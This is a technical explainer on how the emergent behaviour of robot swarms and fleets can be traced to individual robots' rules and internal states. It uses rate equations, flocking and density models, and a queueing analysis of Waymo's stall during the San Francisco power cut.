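# Explaining the emergent behaviour of robot groups from the robots' internal state

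## What is emergent behaviour in a group of robots, and what would explain it?

A multi-robot system consists of two or more robots that act in the same space and affect one another. Examples include warehouse carts that share aisles and the robotaxis that one company runs in a city. According to *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026), the field arose because a single robot has limited sensor range and battery life, while a team can cover more ground and keep working when a member fails. A swarm is a multi-robot system with many robots, local sensing and no central controller. A flock of starlings is a natural counterpart, since each bird responds to the birds near it and none directs the flock.

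Groups of robots sometimes behave in ways that none of their controllers specify, such as flocking or blocking one another in a doorway until none of them moves. Researchers call this emergent behaviour. Explaining it means connecting what an observer sees the group do with what was happening inside the individual robots at the time.

Explaining each robot separately does not explain the behaviour of the group. Suppose four delivery robots reach a crossing together and each gives way to the robot on its right. Each robot's log correctly records why it is waiting, but none records that all four are stuck waiting for each other in a loop. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) note in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* that a swarm's behaviour need not be the sum of what its robots do. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with swarms in disaster response,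 warns that explanations alone may not reveal distributed coordination, and recommends linking them to records of model versions and operational events.

### Policies, written and trained

A policy is the rule or trained network that turns what a robot observes into what it does. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote a policy by hand, simple enough for anyone to read in a minute, as a baseline for small wheeled robots that carry food items to a nest. A robot steers away from any wall within 8 centimetres and any other robot within 12 centimetres. Otherwise, if it holds an item, it heads for the nest. If it holds nothing, it follows signs of food, or trail information if there are none, and wanders when it has neither.

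A trained policy has no such list. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), a training algorithm adjusts several interacting policies by trial and reward. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sorts the methods by whether training and execution are centralised. A central controller can choose every robot's action, but the number of joint actions and observations it must handle grows exponentially with the number of robots. Alternatively, each robot can learn and act alone. The most common approach is to train the policies with central information and then have each robot act on its own observations, which is called decentralised execution.

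*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formal version. Robot $i$ draws its action from $\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$, where $\pi_i$ is its policy and $o_i$ its local observation. During training, a critic network may estimate future reward with $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which takes in the full state $s$ and the actions of all $N$ robots. The robots don't use the critic at execution, so an investigator who examines a deployed robot will not find the one network that received information about the whole group.

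### Collective and emergent behaviour

Group behaviour is what the robots do together, described at the level of the group. Jin and colleagues call it collective behaviour, whether it comes from central control, explicit programming or self-organisation. They reserve "emergent" for collective behaviour that arises from local perception, interactions among robots and feedback from the environment, and that nobody specified in an individual robot or a central controller.

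The difference lies in how a pattern came about, so it may not be visible in the pattern itself. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, compare a starling flock with a drone light show that draws a bird and with a charity race in Chicago, where more than 75,000 rubber ducks drift down the river in what looks like a flock. Most people accept the starlings as a swarm and reject the ducks. Engineers look at the drones' successful result and tend to call them a swarm, while biologists and psychologists look at the process and disagree. Under the definitions of Jin and colleagues, the show is collective but not emergent if a planner computed the flight paths in advance.

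In engineered swarms, a single task can involve both designed and emergent behaviour. For their trained controller, Jin and colleagues specify the phases a robot can be in (searching or carrying, for example), the permitted switches between phases, and the fields that draw robots towards food, nest or trail. The network learns how strongly to weight the fields and when to switch phases. The route the robots settle into between food and nest counts as emergent because the designers didn't specify it, whereas they did build in the behaviour of bringing food home.

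### What an observer can tell from outside

Vega and Nowzari argue for a stronger claim, that emergence depends on the observer. They separate what an observer can measure, such as positions, from latent states such as a robot's memory. From the measurements the observer computes summary numbers, or markers, and a group behaviour is present when its markers fall within a set fixed beforehand. "Milling", for instance, requires an average speed above zero and a "circliness" of zero, where

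$$\text{circliness} = \frac{\max_i r_i - \min_i r_i}{\min_i r_i}$$

and $r_i$ is the distance of robot $i$ from the centre of the group.

Their running example has six agents that move round a circle, evenly spaced and at constant speed. The markers confirm milling. What lies behind it could be any of these:

- The six are parts of one rigid object, like the ducks on a merry-go-round. Nothing emerges, because there is only one thing.
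- An outside force carries six separate objects round, and none affects another. Vega and Nowzari call this nominal emergence.
- Each robot has a one-bit sensor. It turns one way when another robot is in its field of view and the other way when none is. This is weak emergence, since feedback among the robots produces the circle.
- Each robot runs a controller designed to circle a target and keep its distance from its neighbours. Vega and Nowzari class this as weak emergence too, but deny that it is a swarm, because the controllers already aim at the circle. On the stricter definition of Jin and colleagues it would not be emergent at all.

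The trajectories are identical, so analysing them alone cannot distinguish the cases. Vega and Nowzari propose more generally that whenever a behaviour arises through one type of emergence, some other system shows the same observable behaviour through the type below it. They support this with the example but do not prove it.

Other researchers whom they cite disagree. Some hold that emergence depends only on the observer's resolution (the finest difference the observer can make out) and scope (what the observer counts as part of the system). Others hold that a phenomenon is emergent or not regardless of what anyone knows about it. This is a good objection, because the four systems differ in whether and how one agent affects the next. That is a fact about the agents, and an observer who guesses wrong is mistaken. But the example does support a narrower claim that matters more for explanation,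 which is that watching from outside doesn't settle which process is at work.

Anyone explaining a group behaviour should therefore fix the marker that defines it, and state the resolution, scope and prior knowledge behind the description, before looking for causes. They also need evidence beyond the trajectories. This can come from records from inside the robots or from an intervention, which means changing one thing on purpose and observing the result. For example, if one of the six agents is held still, a rigid ring stops or breaks, while drifting objects carry on as before. Robots with one-bit sensors start to turn differently as the stationary robot enters or leaves their view, and robots with a spacing controller rearrange themselves around the target.

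### Inside the robot

A robot's internal state is everything inside it that shapes its next action, from stored variables to network activations. Its decision state is the part that selects actions, and includes goals, plans, beliefs and estimated values. Its safety state is the part that represents risk or fitness to act, and includes confidence, fault flags, fallback modes and requests for help.

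| Robot | Decision state | Safety state |
|---|---|---|
| Food carrier with hand-written rules | Whether it holds an item; which cue it is following | Whether a wall or another robot is inside the avoidance distance |
| Simulated forager with a trained network | Activations that set its speed and turning | Activations that track how much food it has left |
| Robotaxi | Planned path; estimate of whether a pedestrian will step out | Confidence in its perception; fault flags; pull-over mode; an open request to a remote operator |

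An engineer named every variable in the food carrier, so its state is trivial to read. The forager's activations have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent. A robotaxi can combine named flags with trained networks. The explanation should include safety states because they affect the group as well as the individual robot. When the safety states of many robotaxis trigger a stop at the same time, the fleet stalls, as one did in San Francisco.

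The forager in the table comes from *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2025), which gave simulated foragers a small recurrent network. The network's inputs were what the forager's sensing rays hit, the forager's own motion and its food store. An evolutionary algorithm selected networks only for the food a forager held at the end of a run, with no reward for staying together. When the researchers removed the food patches, the foragers still gathered, and they gathered more closely the less food they had left. A plausible reason is that food is often hidden from view, so a neighbour is a sign that some may be near, and a forager with low reserves gains most from acting on that sign.

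Chaturvedi and colleagues then found activations in the network that were sensitive to stored food. In test runs with two foragers, they clamped these activations at values that represent low reserves, and gathering began sooner. The test was small, since one of the full simulations has 300 foragers, and the foragers are simulated discs that pass through each other without colliding. Even so, it showed that changing a variable inside the robot changed the group's behaviour, which a correlation between hunger and crowding could not have shown.

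### The problem stated exactly

The problem starts with the internal states $z_1(t), \dots, z_N(t)$ of the $N$ robots and a description of the group over time. The description consists of markers $M(t)$ and the set of marker values that counts as the behaviour. The task is to find which internal states and which interactions between robots produced the behaviour, and to support the claim with an intervention or a prediction. For the foragers, $M$ is the average spacing, the states are the activations that track food, and the interaction is one forager's ray striking another.

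In an intervention, researchers change the internal state they suspect of causing the behaviour and check whether the behaviour disappears or starts at a different time. In a prediction, they use the suspected cause to forecast what the group will do in a situation that played no part in finding it. Intervention gives stronger evidence, because a variable can track a behaviour without causing it. For example, batteries run down during a warehouse shift, and congestion may build up over the same hours, but charging the batteries might not reduce the congestion. Investigators can't rerun a real incident, so they depend on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had something been different. When a counterfactual comes from a simulator, its reliability is limited by the simulator's accuracy.

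There are also many possible causes to search through. Ten robots form 90 ordered pairs in which one robot could affect another, and 1,024 possible subsets, without counting the activations inside each robot. A specific question can narrow the search. Naiseh and colleagues surveyed 26 swarm experts, one of whom asked, "Why did the swarm follow this route, not another one?" This calls for a contrastive explanation, which only needs to cover what made the swarm take one route rather than the other. Whatever the question, a faithful explanation identifies what actually produced the behaviour, whether or not people find it convincing.

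Detecting emergent behaviour is much easier than explaining it and may not require the robots' internal states. In one of Vega and Nowzari's simulations, agents that start from random positions begin to mill after about 100 seconds. The marker crosses its threshold then, which shows when milling began but not why. In *MACIE*, Weinberg (2025) proposes a "synergy index" to separate collective effects from individual contributions. A high score would indicate that the robots' interaction mattered, but not how they interacted.

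Predicting a group's behaviour is also different from explaining it. Jin and colleagues describe the swarm as a density that flows, spreads and converts from one phase to another. Such a model can forecast where robots will gather without referring to any particular robot. An engineer may know exactly why two robots deadlocked in a doorway and still be unable to forecast the next deadlock, if it depends on a difference of a fraction of a second in when the robots arrive.

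### What an explanation can name

Naiseh and colleagues gave experts a scenario in which a swarm of drones, sent to search for survivors after a hurricane, suddenly stops on its way. Some experts suggested that the drones were avoiding obstacles, others that they were recharging as planned. The experts' own questions were most often about which robots, and how many, had contributed to a decision. Because the scenario was invented, their answers show what people look for rather than what stops real swarms. An explanation of the halt could name a robot, an input, an internal variable or an interaction, and the available methods differ in which of these they identify.

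One kind of explanation names the robot responsible, for example by saying that one drone stopped and the rest held position behind it. Weinberg's method intervenes on each agent's actions and divides the outcome among the agents using Shapley values, which average what each agent adds over all the orders in which the agents could join. An engineer can learn from the result which drone to inspect, but not why it stopped.

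Other methods attribute the behaviour to an input, such as the distance to the nearest neighbour. SHAP uses Shapley values to divide a model's output among its input features. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) applies it to trained swarm policies, then retrains them with some features masked to find which features the group behaviour collapses without. Because retraining produces a new policy, the masking test shows which inputs the robots need to learn the behaviour, and these may differ from the inputs the original policy relied on.

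An internal variable, such as the forager's record of its reserves, explains why the same input can lead to different actions at different times. Finding such a variable requires access to the network and a way to discover what its activations represent.

Interactions between robots explain some behaviour, and the circling robots with one-bit sensors are a clear example. If their sensors are covered, each robot turns at a constant rate for ever on its own small circle. The common ring disappears, even though every robot still works and runs the same program. These robots have no memory, so no stored variable could explain the ring either. The ring depended on which robot saw which other robot, and when.

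## How do simple rules for each robot produce a pattern that no robot contains?

No single robot contains a pattern such as that ring, but engineers who wrote the controller themselves can often calculate the pattern in advance. They use the rule that one robot follows to work out how often each kind of change happens across the group, and then derive an equation for the whole group. The equation tracks a quantity such as the share of robots at a site, without distinguishing individual robots.

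### Two sites, two rules

Suppose a swarm has to gather at one of two equally good sites, A and B. Let $x$ be the fraction of robots at A. Each robot checks on other robots, picked at random, $r$ times a minute.

Under a copy-one rule, a robot looks at one other robot and goes to that robot's site. A move from B to A happens when a robot at B (probability $1-x$) looks at a robot at A (probability $x$), so its probability is $x(1-x)$. A move from A to B has the same probability, so the average change is zero for any value of $x$. The group still drifts, because chance sends a few more robots one way than the other, until all the robots are at one site. The probability that this site is A equals the fraction of robots that started there.

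Under a two-agree rule, a robot looks at two others and moves only if both are at the other site. Moves to A now have probability $(1-x)x^2$ and moves to B have probability $x(1-x)^2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\left[(1-x)x^2 - x(1-x)^2\right] = r\,x(1-x)(2x-1).$$

This rate equation gives how fast the group changes from its current state. The rate is zero at an even split, but the balance is unstable. Once slightly more than half the robots are at A, $2x-1$ is positive and the majority grows. At $x = 0.55$ the rate is $0.55 \times 0.45 \times 0.10\,r$, or about $0.025r$, towards A. In a swarm of 1,000 robots, A gains a net 25 robots in each round, where a round is the time in which every robot checks once. The rate increases as the majority grows, and after about six rounds 95% of the swarm is at A.

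If 550 of 1,000 robots start at A, the two-agree rule brings the whole swarm to A in more than 99.9% of runs. The copy-one rule does so in 55% of runs, and on average it needs nearly 700 rounds to bring the swarm together at either site. Yet the robots' logs are similar under both rules. A robot following the copy-one rule records "at B, saw a robot at A, moved to A", and one following the two-agree rule records "at B, saw two robots at A, moved to A". Robots under the two-agree rule move half as often, but no log contains a tendency to gather. That tendency is the difference between how many robots across the whole swarm move to A and how many move to B, and each robot contributes only its own moves to those totals.

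The equation describes an average, which is most reliable for large swarms. With 100 robots, 55 of them at A, a swarm following the two-agree rule still ends up at B in about 15% of runs, because chance moves can reverse a small lead. The equation also assumes that a robot is equally likely to look at any other robot. Real robots with short-range sensors would mostly see others at their own site, so they might hardly move.

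### Counting feedback with an urn

Hamann (2013), in *Towards Swarm Calculus*, looked for models general enough to fit many swarms, and accepted the loss of individual detail as the price. One of them represents a choice between two options as an urn of red and blue marbles. In each round someone draws a marble, notes its colour and puts it back. With probability $P$, a marble of the other colour then changes to the colour drawn, which is positive feedback. Otherwise a marble of the drawn colour changes to the other one, which is negative feedback. If $s$ is the fraction of blue marbles, adding up the four possible cases gives the average change in the number of blue marbles per round:

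$$\Delta B(s) = 4\left(P(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A majority grows when $P$ is above one half and shrinks when $P$ is below it. In a real swarm the feedback may depend on how far the decision has gone, so Hamann sets $P(s) = \varphi \sin(\pi s)$, which is highest at an even split and zero at unanimity. The constant $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the feedback. Up to $\varphi = 0.5$, the swarm stays near an even split. Above that value, the even split is unstable and the swarm settles on a majority whose size depends on $\varphi$. The largest majority, at $\varphi = 1$, is five-sixths of the swarm, so the model leaves a lasting minority, unlike the two-agree rule.

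For someone who has to explain an existing swarm, it helps that the calculation also runs in reverse. An observer counts the robots' changes of decision while the blue share is $s$. If a fraction $f$ of them go from red to blue, then

$$P(s) = \frac{f - 1 + s}{2s - 1}.$$

The formula has no value at $s = 0.5$, where positive and negative feedback have the same effect. At other values of $s$, it gives the feedback from observed behaviour alone. For the two sites, it gives $P = 0.5$ at every split for the copy-one rule and $P = 1$ for the two-agree rule.

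Another of Hamann's examples shows that an average can hide how individual swarms behave. Simulated robots have to move towards a light, but their sensors detect only whether the light is visible, not its direction. A robot shaded by another lets its neighbours come closer before turning away than a lit robot does, and this difference pushes the swarm towards the light. No robot contains the direction of travel. In runs with 16 to 40 robots, swarms either advanced or stayed in place while their robots made repeated U-turns. The average speed fell between those of the two groups and described neither. The simulation had no noise, so the robots' starting positions and headings alone determined which swarms got stuck, and an explanation of a stuck swarm would have to include them.

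### Many rules fit one pattern

Going from the pattern back to the rule is harder. Suppose the robots at the two sites follow a majority rule, under which each looks at three others and goes wherever most of them are. The chance of finding a majority at A is $3x^2 - 2x^3$, and the net flow is

$$(1-x)(3x^2-2x^3) - x(1-3x^2+2x^3) = x(1-x)(2x-1).$$

This is the rate equation of the two-agree rule. The table shows the counts an observer could expect in one round with 550 robots at A and 450 at B.

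| Rule | Moves to A | Moves to B | Net gain at A | Feedback $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-one | 248 | 248 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-agree | 136 | 111 | 25 | 1 |
| Majority of three | 259 | 234 | 25 | 0.75 |

An observer who records only the share of robots at A sees the same average rise under the two-agree and majority rules. Counting individual moves distinguishes these two rules, but it doesn't show which rule the robots follow, because other rules can produce similar counts. Robots that follow the two-agree rule and also copy a single robot half as often would make about 260 moves to A and 235 to B, almost the same as under the majority rule.

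Cazenille, Bredeche and Halloy (2016), in *Automated optimisation of multi-level models of collective behaviour*, ran into the same freedom with more realistic controllers. They started from a rate equation for cockroaches that choose between two identical shelters, which earlier experiments with live insects had supported. Without robots in the group, the number $x_i$ in shelter $i$ changes as

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \mu\, x_e\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{S}\right) - \frac{\theta\, x_i}{1 + \rho\,(x_i/S)^n},$$

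where $x_e$ is the number outside and $S$ the capacity of a shelter. Insects enter at a rate that starts at $\mu$ and falls as the shelter fills. They leave at a rate that starts at $\theta$ and falls as company grows, with $\rho$ and $n$ setting how strongly. With the values for the American cockroach, an insect leaves a nearly empty shelter within seconds on average, and a full one after more than two and a half hours. If each shelter has room for less than about 0.8 of the group, the insects split evenly. In larger shelters the even split gives way and they crowd into one.

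Cazenille and colleagues then looked for individual controllers that would produce this group behaviour. One type follows the arena wall, wanders in the middle, and stops in a shelter with a probability that depends on how many others it finds there. The other wanders at constant speed, always stops on reaching a shelter, and leaves with a probability taken from the rate equation. An evolutionary algorithm tuned each type until simulated groups of 50 spread over the shelters much as the equation predicts. It found many different settings that worked, including some in which the wall-following had practically disappeared. Groups of 45 simulated cockroaches and 5 robots chose shelters in the same way as 50 cockroaches, although the robots could move quite differently.

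The settings that govern stopping in a shelter varied much less than the others. The group pattern therefore revealed a good deal about when a robot stays put, which the pattern depends on, but very little about how it travels. Unlike in Vega and Nowzari's example of the six circling agents, the individual trajectories also differed, but an observer who looked only at the shelters would have missed this difference.

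### Flocking models

Rate equations leave out where each robot is, which will not do for flocking. Flocking models keep a position $\mathbf{p}_i$ and a velocity $\mathbf{v}_i$ for every robot. The best known is Reynolds's "boids", whose simulated birds keep clear of their neighbours, match their velocity and stay near the middle of the group. In the Vicsek model, particles move at constant speed and turn towards the average direction of those nearby, with some random error. Lowering the error turns disorder into a common heading. The Cucker–Smale model has each robot adjust its velocity towards everyone else's:

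$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}_i}{dt} = \sum_j \frac{K}{(\sigma^2 + \lVert \mathbf{p}_j - \mathbf{p}_i \rVert)^{\gamma}}\,(\mathbf{v}_j - \mathbf{v}_i).$$

$K$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ set how it weakens with distance. Nothing in the equation keeps robots apart.

Jond (2025), in *A Minimal Model for Emergent Collective Behaviors in Autonomous Robotic Multi-Agent Systems*, adds spacing while keeping the model small. A robot with $n_i$ neighbours in range accelerates according to

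$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}_i}{dt} = \sum_{j}\left[1 - \left(\frac{\delta\, n_i}{\lVert \mathbf{p}_j - \mathbf{p}_i\rVert}\right)^{\alpha}\right](\mathbf{p}_j - \mathbf{p}_i) + \sum_{j}\left[1 - \left(\frac{\eta}{n_i \lVert \mathbf{v}_j - \mathbf{v}_i\rVert}\right)^{\beta}\right](\mathbf{v}_j - \mathbf{v}_i),$$

where both sums run over the neighbours. The position sum draws robots together when they are further apart than $\delta n_i$ and pushes them apart when they are closer. The velocity sum reduces differences in velocity that are larger than $\eta/n_i$ and increases those that are smaller. A high $\eta$ therefore keeps the robots moving in different directions while the position sum holds them together. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only set how sharply a robot reacts.

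Changing $\eta$ alone changes the pattern. Fifteen simulated robots flocked at $\eta = 3$ and formed a disordered but cohesive swarm at $\eta = 12$. Five robots at $\eta = 6$ circled in a vortex, which appeared consistently only in groups of fewer than ten. Larger groups, of up to 300 robots, lost their common heading as $\eta$ rose from 10 to 15. Ten robots also crossed a field with three obstacles, splitting up near one and regrouping afterwards.

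Jond then ties $\delta$ and $\eta$ to each robot's remaining energy. Twenty simulated robots switched from swarming to flocking, which uses less energy, as their reserves ran down. The designer wrote this link into the rules, so anyone can check it, whereas researchers had to search a network for such a link in Chaturvedi and colleagues' foragers. Jond intends the robots to coordinate the change using their neighbours' energy, but in the printed formula a depleted neighbour lowers the energy threshold at which a robot switches, so the robot would keep swarming for longer.

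All of these results come from simulation, and the motion has the general form of flocking, vortices and swarms. Jond doesn't compare it with tracks of real animals or robots, so its accuracy hasn't been measured. The theory also has a gap, because a proof for robots with fixed neighbours concludes that differences in velocity settle at the values that $\eta$ sets, but in the simulated swarming they stayed well away from those values.

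### A swarm as a density

The physics-informed model of Jin and colleagues works with the density $\rho_k$ of robots in each phase $k$ of the task, which changes as

$$\frac{\partial \rho_k}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(\mathbf{u}_k\rho_k) + \nabla\cdot(D_k\nabla\rho_k) + R_k.$$

The velocity $\mathbf{u}_k$ carries robots towards food, nest or some other goal, $D_k$ sets how strongly they spread out from crowded places, and $R_k$ is the net number that switch into the phase. The step back to a single robot is short. The flow of robots at any point is $\mathbf{u}_k\rho_k - D_k\nabla\rho_k$, and dividing it by the density gives the velocity that each robot there should have:

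$$\mathbf{v}_k = \mathbf{u}_k - \frac{D_k}{\rho_k}\nabla\rho_k.$$

A robot can follow this rule if it can estimate how crowded its surroundings are. The same $D_k$ appears in both the robot's controller and the equation for the group, so the link between the two is unusually direct. During the task, each robot's trained network adjusts $D_k$, the pull of the goals and the switching between phases.

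Jin and colleagues tested the model on three tasks in simulation and confirmed the main patterns on small two-wheeled robots called e-pucks. In foraging, the swarm delivered more food than one with a hand-written controller, and it kept delivering, though more slowly, after some robots failed. In navigation, the swarm changed from a circle to a line to pass through a corridor, then re-formed the circle. Its error was smaller than that of a standard controller that steers by attraction and repulsion. In search and rescue, some robots formed a communication chain between base and target that stayed connected when others failed. Versions of the model with fixed parameters did worse on all three tasks.

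These results measure how well the swarm works. Jin and colleagues test how well the equation describes the swarm by comparing the observed density with a reference density proportional to $e^{-\Phi/D}$, where $\Phi$ is the landscape of attraction that the network has set up. They plot the squared difference over time and describe it as bounded, with temporary rises when robots switch phase or regroup. A bounded difference is weak evidence of accuracy, because both densities are finite by construction and the difference could not have grown without limit. The reference also comes from the network's own parameters, and training penalised departures from the density equation. The curves can therefore show that the swarm stayed close to the model it was trained to follow, but not that the equation would describe a swarm trained without it.

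The density doesn't determine the parameters either. Doubling both $\Phi$ and $D$ leaves $e^{-\Phi/D}$ unchanged, so robots that are attracted twice as strongly and spread out twice as strongly settle into the same distribution. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of parameters can produce similar densities, and warn that density estimates become unreliable in very small or scattered swarms. This rules out using them for cases like four delivery robots stuck at a crossing.

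### What changes when a network replaces the rule

When the controller is known, these models show which feature of the rule the pattern depends on and the value at which the pattern changes. To work out what would have happened if robots had needed two witnesses instead of one, an engineer can change the rule and solve the equation again. The answer holds for real robots only as far as the model's assumptions do, particularly those about which robots can see which others.

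Each calculation started from a short list of states a robot can be in and the probability of each switch between them. The designer of a hand-written controller can supply both, but a large trained network has no such list. It takes in many inputs at once, and if it has memory, two robots at the same site with the same neighbours may act differently because of what each encountered earlier. The share of robots at A is then not enough to predict how that share will change. A model of Chaturvedi and colleagues' foragers would need stored food as an extra variable, and an engineer has to know that before writing the equation.

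One way round this is to measure the switching from outside, as Hamann's formula allows. This shows how strongly a trained swarm reinforces its own majority under the conditions of the measurement, but not what in the network produces the reinforcement. The other way is to restrict the network, as Jin and colleagues do, so that it can act only through quantities that appear in the group equation. The equation then explains everything that follows from the network's choices. If the swarm scatters too early, an engineer can trace this to a rise in $D$, but has to look inside the network to learn why $D$ rose.

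## How can the robots' safety states bring a fleet to a halt?

Rate equations can also describe a robotaxi fleet, where the important switch is between driving and waiting. A safety state often triggers this switch. A car that is unsure whether to go on stops and asks for help. This is sensible for one car, but during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars stopped to ask for help within the same few hours that they blocked streets.

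### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, flashed their hazard lights and stopped short of dark intersections, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve round them. To people in the street, a lost connection, a perception failure or an order from headquarters could all have looked like this.

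Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes also ask remote staff to confirm that they should go. According to Axios's *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the remote worker doesn't take over the driving but advises the car on the safest action, and the car then normally proceeds. Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some cars waited too long for a reply.

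A filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis, gives the timeline. Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for hours. At about 3 PM it began to return cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back.

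The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reporting on a city hearing in March 2026, said that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. The first figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer between noon and 11 PM, but only 829 cars in the affected area, so some cars must have stopped more than once. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and the remainder matches the 63 retrievals. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the number of cars that stood at a dark signal waiting for a reply is unknown.

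The consequences were serious in a few cases. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that city staff called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote soon after the blackout, considers whether the slow replies came from a failure of the wireless network, advice that the cars rejected, or a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* states as fact that the cars lost contact when the 5G network died. But a dead network would have prevented requests from arriving, and Waymo says in its filing that it received far more than usual. A patchy network could still have slowed some replies. CBS News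 also reports Waymo's statement that the system was overwhelmed, with about 70 remote staff on duty for the whole global fleet. Overload is the better-supported explanation, but the evidence for it comes from Waymo. Time-stamped records of the requests and replies would show which explanation is right.

### How a queue can stop a third of a fleet

An invented example shows how abruptly such a fleet can come to a halt. Suppose there are 1,000 cars on the road, and each moving car meets a dark traffic signal every five minutes. Remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute, and each request takes one minute. Let $p$ be the share of crossings at which a car asks for confirmation, and $W$ the number of stopped cars.

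If $p$ is 5%, the fleet makes about 10 requests a minute. Staff can answer each one immediately, so about 10 cars are stopped at any time.

If $p$ is 15%, the fleet starts out making 30 requests a minute. Staff can't keep up, and the number of stopped cars changes as

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \frac{(1000 - W)\,p}{5} - 20.$$

At first the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. Growth slows as more cars stop, because a stopped car makes no new requests. The queue stops growing when 333 cars are stopped and the 667 still moving make 20 requests a minute. After an hour, about 280 cars are stopped.

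| Share of crossings that prompt a request | Cars stopped in the long run | Average length of a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1 minute |
| 12% | 167 | 8 minutes |
| 15% | 333 | 17 minutes |
| 30% | 667 | 33 minutes |

Requests begin to exceed what staff can answer just above 10%. Below that point, a more cautious car has very little effect on the fleet, and an engineer who tested the cars in small outages would see no problem. Waymo says its confirmation rules date from its early deployment and worked well in smaller outages.

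The difference between 5% and 15% would be hard to see in the individual cars' logs. In both cases, a car records that it met a dark signal, asked for confirmation, received it and drove on. Only the waiting time changes, and that depends on the number of requests ahead in the queue, which no car stores.

The example also shows two ways to reduce the number of stopped cars. With $p$ at 15%, raising capacity from 20 to 30 requests a minute would reduce it from 333 to about 29. Lowering $p$ to 5% would reduce it to 10 without adding staff. Waymo mainly chose to lower $p$. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and at the March hearing its product director said that cars notified of a regional outage needn't contact remote staff at dark lights, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo also added an internal alert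 for sudden rises in requests about dark lights, so that staff can react before a long queue forms.

Waymo introduced the check because a car might misjudge a dark intersection, so with the lower $p$, cars have to judge more of these intersections correctly without help. Nobody outside Waymo can put real numbers into the equation, because the company hasn't published how many crossings led to a request. According to SFCTA, Waymo also declined at the hearing to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

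### Emergence or one shared cause?

The argument for a shared cause is that the cars ran the same software, met the same outage and requested help for the same reason. This shared cause resembles the outside force that moves six separate objects in a circle in Vega and Nowzari's example of the circling agents. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stall an "operational management failure" in dealing with many cars that needed help at once. On that view, the stall happened because too few people were available to answer the cars' requests, and calling it emergent adds nothing to the explanation.

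The halt was arguably emergent. The lights were already dark before 5 PM, and cars still got through. Later, a car stood still for many minutes because other cars had also sent requests, so the cars affected one another through the queue even if they never met. Nobody had programmed the fleet to stop, and each car's rule to wait for an answer doesn't determine how long it will wait.

Both answers are partly right, since the outage explains why so many cars sent requests and the queue explains why they stood for so long. Jin and colleagues' definition of "emergent" requires local perception and interaction among robots, so someone applying it strictly could reject the word here, because the contact ran through a central office. But an explanation that left out the queue would be wrong about why a particular car was still there after 15 minutes.

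Cars also interacted directly. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in images of the blackout. Staff may then have to free one car before another can move, which is hard to manage if the system treats each car as independent. Such blocking can create positive feedback, and the invented fleet illustrates the effect this would have.

Suppose 8% of crossings prompt a request, a rate staff can handle, and the connection to the staff then fails for ten minutes. About 160 cars are stopped by the time the connection returns. Staff can now answer requests faster than new ones arrive, and the fleet is back to normal in under half an hour.

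Now suppose that stopped cars make intersections more confusing, so that $p$ rises by 3 percentage points for every 100 cars stopped. In normal operation, this only raises the number of stopped cars from 16 to 17. But after the same ten-minute failure, just over 200 cars are stopped, and requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Once more than about 106 cars are stopped, the number keeps climbing towards 627 even after the connection is restored.

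Therefore, if a stall continues after its trigger has ended and the backlog has had time to clear, this suggests that the robots are keeping one another stopped. An investigator would need minute-by-minute counts of open requests to look for this in the San Francisco case, but Waymo's filing gives only a single total for eleven hours.

### Other fleet stalls

A stall in Wuhan looks much more like the result of a shared cause. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped there, some in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A message on one passenger's screen said that the driving system had malfunctioned and that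 staff would arrive in five minutes.

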